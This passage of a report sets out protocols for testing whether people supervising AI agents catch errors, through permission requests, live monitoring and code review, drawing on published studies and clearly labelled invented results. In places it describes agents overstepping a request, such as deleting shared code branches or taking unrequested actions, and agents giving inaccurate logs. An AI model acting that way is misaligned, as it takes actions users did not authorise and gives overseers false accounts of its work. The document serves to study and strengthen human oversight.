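When the fault is hidden, participants can't consent to every detail in advance, but they can agree to take part without knowing everything. All 14 radiologists gave written consent, and the hospital's ethics board approved the study. The radiologists still missed 30 percent of the planted cancers, so consenting did not make them vigilant enough to find them all.

An employer could similarly announce that it sometimes studies how people work with the agent, that some of the material may be prepared, and that it won't say when. This may make people slightly more alert, so the study would slightly overstate how well they catch errors. The employer could instead disclose the prepared material only in the debriefing, which would avoid that bias but ask more of the participants' goodwill. Someone independent of the project, preferably an ethics board, should choose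 between the two. Employees also need to be able to decline without their manager finding out.

The planted fault must be harmless even if everyone misses it. Evans and colleagues kept the planted mammograms out of all official reports. In case A, the firm can make the database ignore the planted request whatever the employee answers, while the screen behaves as usual. The firm should test this safeguard before the study and keep a list of every planted fault, with the name of the person responsible for removing it.

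Catching the fault can also cause trouble. An employee who finds live accounts in the list might shut down the agent or start phoning customers. The radiologists learned that a case was planted only when they tried to file a final abnormal report, so their decision could be recorded and any follow-up prevented. The firm needs someone on duty who can step in at the same point.

No overseer should be penalized for missing the fault. One trial gives almost no information about any one person. If 20 overseers each catch 90 percent of such errors, there is an 88 percent chance that at least one will miss this one. Punishing that person would be unfair, and it would teach everyone else to hunt for tests or to reject anything unusual. The tester should store results without names and give managers only the totals. TIP does use individual scores, but these cover a month of trials, and low scores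 lead to training.

Participants should be able to withdraw their data after the debriefing, and those who missed the fault have more reason to do so. If the firm leaves out everyone who withdraws, the result will look better than it should. The firm can count each withdrawal as a failure without looking at the person's data. With 59 participants, two misses and two withdrawals make four failures, which still supports a level of 85 percent.

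## Testing the people who supervise AI agents

In case A, the planted error reaches the employee as a request for permission. People also supervise agents in other ways, and testing one way is little help in judging the rest. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers about how they supervise coding agents. Twelve worked at the same large technology company as the researchers, so habits elsewhere may differ.

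The developers said they set limits before the task starts, draw up a plan with the agent, watch it work, and review the result. Setting limits determines which actions reach a person, but it isn't an override because there is no error to stop yet. Setting limits may also just postpone the decision. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 35 people without software backgrounds wrote rules for a simulated assistant. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them as permission requests.

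The remaining four forms of supervision let a person override something. An override has four steps: seeing the error, recognising it, choosing the right response and completing it in time. Matching the four forms to these steps is an inference.

| Form of supervision | Steps it tests | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Approving a plan | Recognising an error in what the agent intends to do | Errors that arise when the agent carries out the plan |
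| Approving a single action | Seeing what the action would do, recognising the error, choosing a response | Actions that don't trigger a request |
| Watching live | All four, including acting in time | Errors that never appear on the screen |
| Reviewing the finished result | Seeing the error, recognising it, repairing it | Harm that nobody can undo by then |

A good plan can still lead to a bad result. The agent in case A could propose to delete accounts that nobody has used for two years, which is what the firm wants, but then wrongly use logins to measure use. Yet several of the developers treated the plan as a reliable guide to what the agent had done. One looked only at the plan and the outcome and ignored the steps in between.

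Watching an agent as it works tests a supervisor the most, but the developers rarely did this. They mostly gave their agents small tasks and checked the results. Those who caught a problem midway often couldn't correct it. One developer redirected an agent, but it didn't get back on track, so the developer had to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again. Even close attention may not be enough. In *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (2025), people who watched an agent attentively still lost track of whether it was running, stuck or waiting for them.

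People also intervene when the agent has made no error. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) describes users who realised they wanted a particular brand of toothpaste only when they saw the agent choosing one. A count of interventions therefore includes changes of mind as well as corrected errors. *Looks Fine to Me* used programming tasks partly because their results can be checked objectively.

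### Three studies of a web-browsing agent

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* reports three studies of people supervising Magentic-UI, a Microsoft Research system that browses the web, runs code and handles files. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm.

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. They could edit the agent's plan, take over its browser and refuse consequential actions. The table leaves out attempts that ran out of time or hit technical faults.

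| Task | Attempts that person and agent together got wrong |
|---|---|
| Put a pizza in an online shopping cart | 1 of 9 |
| Save a website's tuna appetizers to a file | 5 of 10 |
| Work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 |

The one participant who failed the pizza task didn't notice the error. The agent's log listed three items in the cart, and the participant believed it, but the browser showed only two. In six attempts at the aquarium task, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the correct answer, so a test that counted noticing as success would have passed all three.

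These figures aren't detection rates. The researchers chose tasks that sometimes caused errors and didn't test the agent alone for comparison, so the study can't show how many errors the participants prevented.

The second study tested three ways of summarising an agent's finished run. Participants, eight of whom had also been in the first study, judged whether the agent's answers were right. They recognised wrong answers 39 percent of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52 percent with a short text linked to evidence, and 65 percent with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each summary was tested on different tasks, so task difficulty may explain some of the difference. Participants' written explanations are more informative. Those who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable, much as Dhanorkar's developers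 relied on a reasonable plan.

The last study compared the agent's usual log with the same log plus the checklist. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with each display. Half of the answers were wrong.

| Measure | Log alone | Log with checklist | Effect size (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 73% | 77% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time taken when participants caught a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
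| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

Hedges' g, the effect size used here, is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual values, with a correction for small samples. The 41 seconds saved are about two-thirds of the spread in times. If the times follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen catch with the new display would be faster than one with the old display about two times in three. A randomly chosen confidence rating would be higher with the new display than with the old one nearly three times in four.

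The intervals are wide because the study had only 12 participants. The effect on accuracy could be anything from a moderate loss to a large gain, so the study found no meaningful improvement but can't rule one out. The time saved could be large or zero. The rise in misplaced confidence is the clearest of the three results, but its interval begins barely above zero.

Overall accuracy also doesn't show how many wrong answers participants accepted, which matters most for safety. The published averages imply that they accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. The whole gain from 73 to 77 percent came from correct answers, because participants wrongly rejected two of these with the log alone and none with the checklist. In this sample, the checklist didn't help people catch more errors, and it left them more confident about the ones they missed. They would probably have caught fewer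 at work, since half of the answers in the study were wrong and participants knew that their job was to judge correctness.

A study with 12 participants can refute a claim of a high success rate, but it is too small to establish one. If 10 of the 12 fail, as in the aquarium task, the true success rate is almost certainly below 45 percent. But even if all 12 succeeded, that would not be enough to show that the true rate is at least 85 percent.

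### What approval rates can and can't show

Companies that sell agents have far more data, but most of it is harder to interpret. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported in March 2026 that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, accepted 93 percent of its permission requests. By August the figure was 97 percent, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Anthropic takes such a high rate as a sign that many users approve requests without reading them, which may be true, but the rate alone can't show it. Three invented teams, each handling 1,000 requests, illustrate why.

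| Team | Faulty requests | Faulty requests rejected | Correct requests rejected | Approval rate | Faulty requests approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful users, good agent | 30 | 30 | 0 | 97% | 0 |
| Careless users, poor agent | 100 | 30 | 0 | 97% | 70 |
| Users who reject at random, very good agent | 10 | 0 | 30 | 97% | 10 |

To tell these teams apart, someone has to know which requests were faulty.

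A low approval rate is just as ambiguous. Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the agent's plans, which could mean that they read plans more carefully, or that a plan is a natural point for them to change their minds. Users who approve nearly everything may still be checking the agent's work at other points. In the real coding sessions that *SWE-chat* (2026) analyses, users interrupted the agent in at most 5.2 percent of turns but asked for corrections or otherwise pushed back after about 46 percent of their prompts.

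Approval rates also leave out actions the agent took without asking. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new Claude Code users automatically approve every action in about 20 percent of sessions, rising to more than 40 percent after roughly 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users, so they may be monitoring the agent instead of approving each action.

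Asking people how carefully they check doesn't settle the matter either. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed software practitioners. Of these, 48 percent said they read permission requests carefully, 34 percent said they skim them and 21 percent said they approve by default. People may also supervise carefully in one way but not in another. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers. Among those who said they carefully review most or all of an agent's code, 61 percent often approve at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67 percent of other developers, a difference that isn't statistically significant. A firm therefore can't infer from its developers' careful code reviews that they would stop a dangerous command.

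Response times are informative mainly when they are very short. In one part of Yan's experiment, 34 people each approved or denied 18 actions. They took 142 seconds on average for all 18, or about eight seconds per action. Someone who approves the deletion in case A after eight seconds could hardly have checked a list of 1,200 accounts, though a slower answer wouldn't prove that they had.

Seven of Yan's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Twelve of the 34 participants approved one of these, the permanent deletion of an old work timesheet, yet participants reported feeling highly in control. Yan's figures also show why the right answer has to be beyond dispute. Thirty of the 34 approved an unrequested phone call to the airport to confirm a flight, but many travellers would be glad of such a call.

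The closest precedent for testing case A is an experiment that Anthropic ran with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not what was being studied. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command that would not actually run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Fatigue or habit could explain the drop, but so could differences between testers, since those who click quickly may also get through more requests.

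Anthropic had an interest in the result because it was comparing people with an automatic check that it wanted to make the default. The testers were also working in a practice environment where they had nothing of their own to lose, and the company gives no figure for how often they refused safe commands. Even a large allowance for these problems would not bring 13.6 percent close to 85 percent. The experiment also shows that a person may add little to an automatic check. The check stopped 937 of the same commands and missed 116, of which testers caught only six.

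### A full protocol for case A

No published study seems to combine all the parts of the following protocol. Surprise faults and comparison groups without automation are established methods in driving research, and Anthropic has tried a surprise fault on people supervising an agent. Combining these methods and adapting them to a customer database is an inference from that work.

In this example, the firm has 240 operations staff who handle approval requests. The tester draws 79 of them at random, then randomly assigns 59 to supervise the agent and 20 to do the work without it. The results support the claimed 85 percent only if at most four of the 59 fail.

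The 59 supervisors work normally for a week, and the faulty request arrives at a random point in the second week. At 40 requests per shift, each person will have handled between 200 and 399 by then, well past the 50 after which Anthropic's testers caught so little. Two of each day's 40 requests are sound deletions, on the assumption that this matches the firm's records. Without them, the faulty request would stand out because it was a deletion. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69 percent of respondents said they were less likely to let an agent delete files than to grant it other permissions.

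The agent produces the faulty list itself by applying its last-login rule to a copy of the database. Real agents make similar errors. In an incident that Anthropic describes, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a program's code). The agent searched for matching names and issued a command to delete branches on a shared server, although the user may have meant only those on their own computer. In the test, everyone receives the same 1,200 accounts in the same order, 50 to a page. One of the 30 live accounts is on the first page, so anyone who opens the list has evidence of the error on screen.

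The test must use the approval screen that staff use every day, with the agent's summary and a link to the full list, and the tester must not improve it. According to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), approval requests often show a command instead of its effect on the user's files, and 31 of the 290 problem reports it analysed involved such uninformative requests. A firm whose everyday screen shows only a command has to test that screen.

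The response options must also match. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes products that let users edit an action as well as approve or reject it. If case A's screen had such an option, staff who found a few live accounts could remove them from the list and approve the deletion of the rest.

Nothing on the screen marks this request as special. By contrast, *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) put unnecessary data into five of its 20 permission questions and told participants on every question to be careful. Such warnings suit a study of what people want to share, but not a surprise test.

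There is no countdown either, because the agent in case A waits for an answer. If employees saw a timer like the one in the last of the Magentic-UI studies, which turned red after five minutes, they would know that someone was timing them. The tester still needs a deadline and uses the end of the employee's next shift. A request still unanswered by then counts as a failure, because the employee has delayed the deletion but not prevented it.

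The test continues after a rejection, and the tester scripts the agent's reply so that everyone gets the same second chance. If an employee points out that the list includes paying customers, the agent takes all 30 live accounts off it. If the employee gives no reason or objects only to the size of the request, the agent submits six batches of 200, each with five live accounts.

A participant passes if no list that the firm finally approves contains a live account. If the participant asks a manager, the manager's decision determines the result. A participant who approves the request and regrets it a minute later fails, because the firm can't restore the accounts. The tester separately records whether each participant opened the list and recognised the live accounts, how they responded, and how many sound deletions they rejected.

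The 20 people in the comparison group get the same instruction the firm gave the agent, to delete accounts that nobody has used for two years. They choose the accounts themselves in a copy of the database and have as long as the job normally takes. They fail if they delete any of the same 30 live accounts. Their results show whether the task is hard for anyone or only for people checking someone else's list, but don't affect the verdict on the 59.

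### An invented result and its verdict

All the numbers in this example are invented. The 59 supervisors responded to the faulty request as follows.

| Response | People | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Approved without opening the list | 12 | Fail |
| Opened the list, noticed nothing wrong and approved | 8 | Fail |
| Rejected the request as too large, then approved the six batches unread | 4 | Fail |
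| Removed the live accounts they had spotted and approved the rest | 3 | Fail |
| Rejected the request as too large, then found live accounts in a batch and stopped all six | 2 | Pass |
| Found live accounts and had the agent correct the whole list | 30 | Pass |

Twenty-seven people failed and the rule allows four, so the firm can't claim that 85 percent of its staff would prevent the harm. The result supports a claim of about 43 percent. If the agent makes this error twice a year, the firm should expect to lose customers' data nearly once a year.

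Of the 27 people who failed, 16 didn't see the problem because they never opened the list. Eight had a live account on the screen and didn't recognise it, and three recognised the problem but repaired only part of it. Nobody failed for lack of time. When the 27 were warned and tested again, 24 caught a similar error, so a course on reading payment dates would probably achieve little.

The staff also rejected 35 (4 percent) of the 885 sound deletions that came before the faulty one, so the 32 people who passed weren't simply rejecting everything.

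In the comparison group, six of the 20 people (30 percent) deleted at least one live account, compared with 46 percent of the supervisors. With groups of this size, the difference could easily be chance, so the firm can't say that checking the agent's list is riskier than doing the job by hand. But it has learned that the last-login date misleads people as well as the agent, and it should mark accounts that connect automatically whether or not it keeps the agent. If all 20 had deleted no live accounts, the firm would have had reason to suspect the approval process instead.

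A sensible fix is to display any account with a recent payment directly above the approve button, so that employees see it without opening the list. The firm would then have to repeat the test with some of the 161 employees who haven't taken part, though many will have heard about the first test by then. It should try the new screen on a few warned employees before it uses up another group of 59.

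### Several agents at once, and long absences

The protocol has one person supervising one agent, but many people now supervise more than one. An engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* usually has three or four sessions open and checks in when necessary. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 58 percent of developers found it very or extremely demanding to keep track of changes across files, sessions or agents. Some agents also start sub-agents to do parts of the work, and one practitioner told Salerno and colleagues that it was impossible to perceive what the sub-agents were doing.

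Simple arithmetic can rule out some claims about how many agents one person can supervise. Participants in the last Magentic-UI study took almost four minutes on average to judge one answer. If an employee supervises four agents that each send 40 requests in an eight-hour shift, checking all 160 requests at four minutes each would take more than ten hours. At the eight seconds that Yan's participants spent, it would take 21 minutes. Many requests need less than four minutes, so a firm should measure how long its own staff need for a proper check.

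When agents act without waiting for approval, how often the overseer checks them limits how many errors the overseer can correct in time. Suppose an error can begin at any moment and becomes irreversible ten minutes later. An overseer who checks each agent every 20 minutes will look in time for only half of the errors. If the overseer correctly overrides 90 percent of those, they prevent 45 percent of the harms. With twice as many agents and the same rate of checking overall, the overseer reaches each agent only every 40 minutes and prevents half as many of the harms, or 22.5 percent.

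The claim therefore has to state how many agents each person supervises and how busy the agents are. During the test, all the agents run at once, and the tester plants the fault in one chosen at random. Stopping the wrong agent counts as a failure if the harm still occurs. Stopping all of them prevents the harm but interrupts sound work, so the tester should record it separately. Two simultaneous faults need a separate claim, because the overseer may be occupied with the first until it is too late to stop the second.

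Overseers who step away can also miss errors. Participants in the first Magentic-UI study wanted to leave the agent running and come back later, but many found its record of the work long and repetitive. One said it was hard to go back after missing the moment. Another only noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived out of state, which affects the ticket price, because they happened to be watching.

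A test of returning overseers should have them start the task themselves, so that they know what they asked for, and then leave for as long as they would at work. In the second and third Magentic-UI studies, participants only imagined that they had set the task and come back. The test should also report results for early and late errors separately. An error near the end of a run may be easy to reverse, but hours of later work may depend on an early one, and the overseer should then undo that work as well.

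The test is unnecessary for some runs because nobody is there to stop the agent. Anthropic mentions a company whose research agents work overnight and have code ready for review by morning. If the agent in case A also ran overnight and deleted the accounts at two o'clock, an employee who arrived at eight would be six hours too late, however carefully they read the log. The firm would have to make the agent hold every irreversible action until someone is there. The employee would then find a whole night's requests waiting, and the test should begin with that queue.

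## Testing code review

Code that an agent writes overnight also waits in a queue for code review in the morning. The author of a change, whether a person or an AI agent, opens a pull request that shows the added and removed lines and describes what the change does. Automated tests run on the new code. The reviewer reads the code, comments on particular lines, and either approves it or asks for revisions. Someone then merges the approved code into the program.

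Code review has purposes besides catching bugs. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, point out that it also spreads knowledge of the code and helps new team members settle in. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, add that teams use it to negotiate who is responsible for what. A reviewer can serve these other purposes well, and leave a dozen useful comments on the invoice feature in case B, without noticing that the ownership check is missing.

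Planted errors work better in code review than in most other forms of oversight. The tester knows what is wrong with the code and what would repair it, and the review system already records every comment, revision and decision. The tester can run a hidden test on the approved code to see whether the bug is still there, so the result doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. In case B, the hidden test would try to download another company's invoice.

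### Why counting reverts is not enough

A firm might hope to test code review by counting reverts, the merged changes that developers later undo, instead of planting bugs. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief told them in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The average developer opened 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026. The share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly.

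Human review declined over the same period. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39 to 21 percent. Automated reviews rose from about 19 to 84 percent. The revert data rule out a sudden drop in quality but not a hidden one because, as He and colleagues acknowledge, reverts miss many defects and the growing number of pull requests dilutes their share. The data therefore don't establish that the lost human review had been catching little, or that AI reviewers had replaced it.

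Developers revert a change only if someone notices the harm, traces it to that change and decides to undo it instead of writing a fix. In case B, nobody may notice the harm for months, because leaking an invoice produces no error message. Suppose that developers revert 20 of every 1,000 merged changes for reasons unrelated to review. Reviewers used to miss 10 silent defects per 1,000 changes and now miss 20, and developers revert one in ten of these within the year. Reverts then rise only from 21 to 22 per 1,000, although reviewers miss twice as many defects.

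Counting reviews or comments doesn't show how many bugs reviewers catch either. In the public projects that Agarwal and colleagues analysed, over half of merged agent-written pull requests had no human review in mid-2025, but by early 2026 the unreviewed share had fallen close to the 14 percent usual for human-written ones. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which covers 224 organisations, found that by June 2026 human comments per thousand lines of AI-assisted code had fallen to 36 percent of the early 2024 rate. Oversight seems to be recovering by the first measure and declining by the second.

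The share of changes that people review still matters for the claim. If they review 68 percent of changes and catch 85 percent of the bugs in those, they catch only 58 percent of all bugs, assuming bugs are equally common in the changes nobody reviews.

### Silent defects and confident reviewers

*Looks Fine to Me* measured directly how often people miss errors in an agent's code. Each of its 36 participants had a coding agent write six short Python functions. Two were correct, two had a silent defect that passed the required checks, and two had a blatant defect that failed the checks and that a comment pointed out. The researchers explained that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

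Participants easily spotted the blatant defects, although the paper gives no repair rate for them. They repaired only 28 (39 percent) of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome. The researchers traced how far each attempt got.

| Stage | Attempts that reached it, of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required checks | 65 |
| Checked something specific to the task's requirements | 40 |
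| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Repaired it | 26 |

Participants repaired the other two defects without a targeted check. In one task, the agent's function was supposed to total each member's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily reveal this. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

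People stayed confident partly because almost everyone had checked something and found nothing wrong, but many of those checks could not have exposed the defect. One participant said of the supplied tests and the required checks, "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct". In 34 of the 43 attempts that left a silent defect in place, participants rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they had repaired the defect. Confidence did not become a better guide to whether they had repaired it after the researchers showed them their results halfway through.

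Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they repaired the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. The difference doesn't prove that slower reviewing catches more bugs, because repairing a bug also takes time.

The study's pass criterion is strict enough for a controllability test, because participants had to hand over working code. But four of each person's six tasks contained a defect, so few defects were real surprises. Participants repaired 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round of three tasks. They then saw their results, which one participant said suggested there might be a trap, and repaired 18 of 35 in the second round. The first round is therefore closer to a surprise test, although about half of the participants had met a blatant defect before they reached the silent one. The 10 repairs out of 36 support a controllability level of only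 about 16 percent.

Vigilance may also fade quickly. Participants repaired 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a blatant one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the evidence is weak, but a tester should still avoid planting a bug right after a visible failure.

The 39 percent is not an estimate for professional reviewers, because participants were 19 to 35 years old, mostly rated their Python as intermediate, wore gaze-tracking glasses, and had nothing at stake. The six beginners repaired 17 percent of silent defects, and the seven advanced programmers repaired 57 percent. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The result also depends heavily on the bug. Nine of 12 participants repaired the refund error, but only one of 12 repaired a scheduling error that merged back-to-back classes.

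In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) found similar overconfidence among 86 programmers. Each read ten short functions with an AI-written assertion, a line of code stating what must be true of the function's result. They judged 74 percent of the correct assertions accurately but only 49 percent of the incorrect ones, no better than chance, and were about equally confident in both cases. Explanatory comments didn't help overall. Poor comments led to worse judgements than accurate comments did, and to more confidence than no comment. A planted pull request should come with the description the agent would normally write, because a fluent description may help mislead reviewers.

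### When an AI has already reviewed the code

Many reviewers now see an AI's opinion of a change before they form their own. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports a survey in which 79 percent of developers used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) reports that developers at the Swedish company WirelessCar generally preferred AI-led reviews, but reviewers can like a tool that doesn't help them catch more bugs.

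*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of AI reviewers, cites a controlled experiment as a warning against trusting AI reviews too much. In that experiment, *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024), 29 developers with an average of 11 years' programming experience reviewed 12 small programs in which the researchers had planted 48 issues. The developers started 24 reviews from scratch, 24 from a review by ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-4, and 24 from a list of every planted issue, which the researchers passed off as AI-written.

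| Measure | No AI review | ChatGPT's review first | Complete list first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of issues reported | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Median share of planted issues found | 50% | 50% | Usually 100% |
| Average time | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

ChatGPT's review led developers to report more issues, but the extra ones were mostly minor. On a severity scale from 1 to 3, two outside developers gave the planted issues an average of 2.2 and ChatGPT's additional issues 1.6. ChatGPT found 42 percent of the planted issues on average, so reviewers who started from its list added few of their own and concentrated on the lines it had flagged. The differences in time and confidence between reviewers with and without ChatGPT's review were not statistically significant.

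The experiment included too few reviews to show that ChatGPT's review made no difference. According to the published statistical model, ChatGPT's review could have halved or doubled the odds of finding a planted issue. AI reviewers have also improved. Yang and colleagues found that the best agent in July 2026 named 72 percent of known bugs in its top five comments, compared with 48 percent for a model from February, though agents did considerably worse on private company code. The reviews that started from a complete list suggest that people would report most of the issues a better AI finds, but they don't show whether people would find the issues it misses.

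Yang and colleagues estimate that people and the best agent could together catch 82 percent of bugs, which is probably too high for the same reason. The estimate adds the bugs the agent found to those human reviewers had found by themselves. People who read the agent's comments first might look less widely and miss some bugs they would have caught alone.

Earlier experiments summarised by Tufano and colleagues also found that presentation affects what reviewers notice. In one, with 85 participants, existing comments helped people find certain kinds of bugs they would otherwise have overlooked. In another, with 106 participants, reviewers were more likely to find a bug in the files they saw first. A test should therefore keep the comments and files in the order reviewers normally see.

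### A full protocol for case B

Researchers have long planted bugs to study code review. This protocol also gives each reviewer just one bug, places it in the ordinary queue without warning, and fixes the pass criterion in advance. These features are inferred from the driver test.

If 90 developers review code for the product, the tester draws 40 of them at random. The result supports the provisional 85 percent only if at most two of the 40 fail.

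The best bug to plant is one that earlier reviewers missed. Yang and colleagues found such bugs by taking the lines that a repair had changed or deleted and finding the pull request that had last touched them. This can identify the wrong pull request, such as one that merely tidied the code, so they added further checks. The finished benchmark also includes bugs that reviewers had caught. In a sample of 40 of its cases, 37 were valid. The method can miss bugs like the one in case B, because a repair that only adds a missing check doesn't change or delete any lines that could be traced. For these bugs, the tester would have to look for the pull request that first introduced the feature.

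If the records contain no suitable bug, a bug the agent makes while building similar features is a better substitute than an old human-written one. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) found that AI-written code was simpler and more repetitive than human-written code but contained more high-risk security vulnerabilities. For tests that use other kinds of faults, *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) reviews research on the types of bugs that AI produces.

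The tester can't plausibly submit the same invoice feature 40 times, and colleagues can normally see each other's pull requests. The tester therefore prepares ten features that let customers download a document, such as an invoice, contract or delivery note. Each change is about 300 lines long and lacks the same ownership check. Four reviewers from different teams receive each change, and the review system shows it only to them. Beforehand, developers who are outside the sample and know there is a bug try all ten to make sure they are similarly difficult. Because the features involve different documents, the claim has to cover customers' documents in general, not just invoices.

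Each planted pull request arrives on a random day within a month, among the reviewer's usual work. It comes from the agent's normal account, with the usual kind of description and the same label as other AI-written code. Labels can affect how people review code. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) showed 32 practitioners human-written code, some of it falsely labelled as AI-written. The practitioners looked at the labelled code for longer, although their eye movements suggested that they were no more thorough. The researchers had planted faults in the code but did not score whether anyone found them.

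#### Four choices that change the difficulty

The type of bug determines what a reviewer needs to know. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) tested AI reviewers on code that broke a convention of its field, such as the accepted way to estimate an interest rate between two known ones. Detection ranged from 0 to 100 percent across bugs. In all five reviews of the interest-rate function, the AI raised a different concern and declared the code correct. Yang and colleagues found that the odds of an AI reviewer catching a bug were 2.6 times as high when the bug was visible in the changed lines. Such visible bugs made up 46 percent of bugs in public projects but only 23 percent in private company code. If people have the same difficulty, a test that uses only visible bugs will overstate how well they review a company's code.

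In the same benchmark, AI reviewers missed more bugs in longer changes, and earlier research cited in the paper found the same for human reviewers. The programs in the experiment by Khojah and colleagues averaged only 77 lines. A firm shouldn't shorten the planted change to save its reviewers' time, and a result from a 300-line change doesn't show how well reviewers would check one of 1,000 lines.

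The tester should run the firm's complete set of automated tests on the planted change and choose another bug if any test fails, because a failure would reveal the bug. Reviewers should be free to run the code and use their usual AI assistants.

If an AI reviewer normally comments first, it should do the same in the test. The tester runs the AI on each planted change several times beforehand. If the AI always points out the missing check, the test shows only whether people act on its warnings. To find out what people catch that the AI doesn't, the tester needs a version of the bug that the AI misses, and should still show reviewers the AI's other comments. Such bugs may be hard for people too. Yang and colleagues describe a case in which every AI model approved a faulty condition because a code comment and the pull request's description both said that it worked as intended, and a human reviewer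 would read the same text.

Tufano and colleagues recommend showing reviewers the AI's review only after they have submitted their own. A firm could try this in a separate experiment, but the main test should keep the order reviewers are used to.

#### Keeping the bug out of live code

In case B, merged code goes live automatically. The merge button has to appear to work normally, but the tester can direct the merge to a copy of the program that customers can't reach. As a second barrier, the system that releases new code blocks anything on a list of planted changes. Before the study, the tester uses a harmless change to confirm that each barrier works without the other. The planted code also has to stay out of the version that colleagues and AI agents build on, or they may copy the mistake.

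#### Scoring what reviewers do

Reviewers can notice a problem without understanding it, or understand it and still approve a bad repair. The tester therefore scores detection, diagnosis and repair separately. The results below are invented.

| Score | What counts | Reviewers, of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Questions who can download the document | 27 |
| Correct diagnosis | Points out that the code never checks which company owns the document | 24 |
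| Correct repair | Approves only code that passes the hidden test | 22 |

Two people who don't know the reviewers score the comments independently. This can work well. In the experiment by Tufano and colleagues, two of the researchers disagreed about only three of 72 reviews.

The agent follows a script. If a reviewer explains that the ownership check is missing, the agent adds a correct one. If a reviewer only asks whether the code handles permissions, the agent replies that every download requires a login and changes nothing. In the invented result, three reviewers accepted this answer. Two others diagnosed the problem, but the repairs they wrote relied on a company number in the web address, which any user could change. As in case A, the test continues if a reviewer rejects the change for an unrelated reason, and a reviewer who passes the change to a colleague gets the colleague's result.

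Only a correct repair counts towards the verdict. Eighteen reviewers failed to make one, and the rule allows two failures. The result supports a controllability level of about 41 percent. If four such defects reach reviewers each year, the firm should expect nearly two leaks a year. Thirteen of the 18 never questioned who could download the document, so reminding reviewers to check ownership might help more than training them to write the repair.

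### Estimating how many bugs reviewers miss

Planted bugs can also help to estimate how many natural bugs get past reviewers. If reviewers find 60 percent of the planted bugs, and natural bugs are equally easy to find, they presumably find 60 percent of those too. This gives a simple formula:

> estimated natural bugs = natural bugs found × planted bugs ÷ planted bugs found

Suppose a firm plants 40 different bugs over a year, one for each of 40 reviewers, and the reviewers find 24 of them. In the same period, they find 90 natural bugs, all confirmed to be real. The estimated total number of natural bugs is 90 × 40 ÷ 24, or 150, so reviewers missed about 60. This estimate is rough even if the method is sound. With 24 finds out of 40, the true detection rate could plausibly be between 43 and 75 percent, so reviewers could have missed between about 30 and 118 natural bugs.

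The estimate will be wrong if planted bugs are easier or harder to find than natural ones. The spread between tasks in *Looks Fine to Me* shows how large the error could be. Nine of 12 people repaired the refund error, but only one of 12 repaired the scheduling error. If reviewers found 90 natural bugs, the estimate of missed bugs would be 30 with planted bugs that were all like the refund error, and 990 with planted bugs that were all like the scheduling error.

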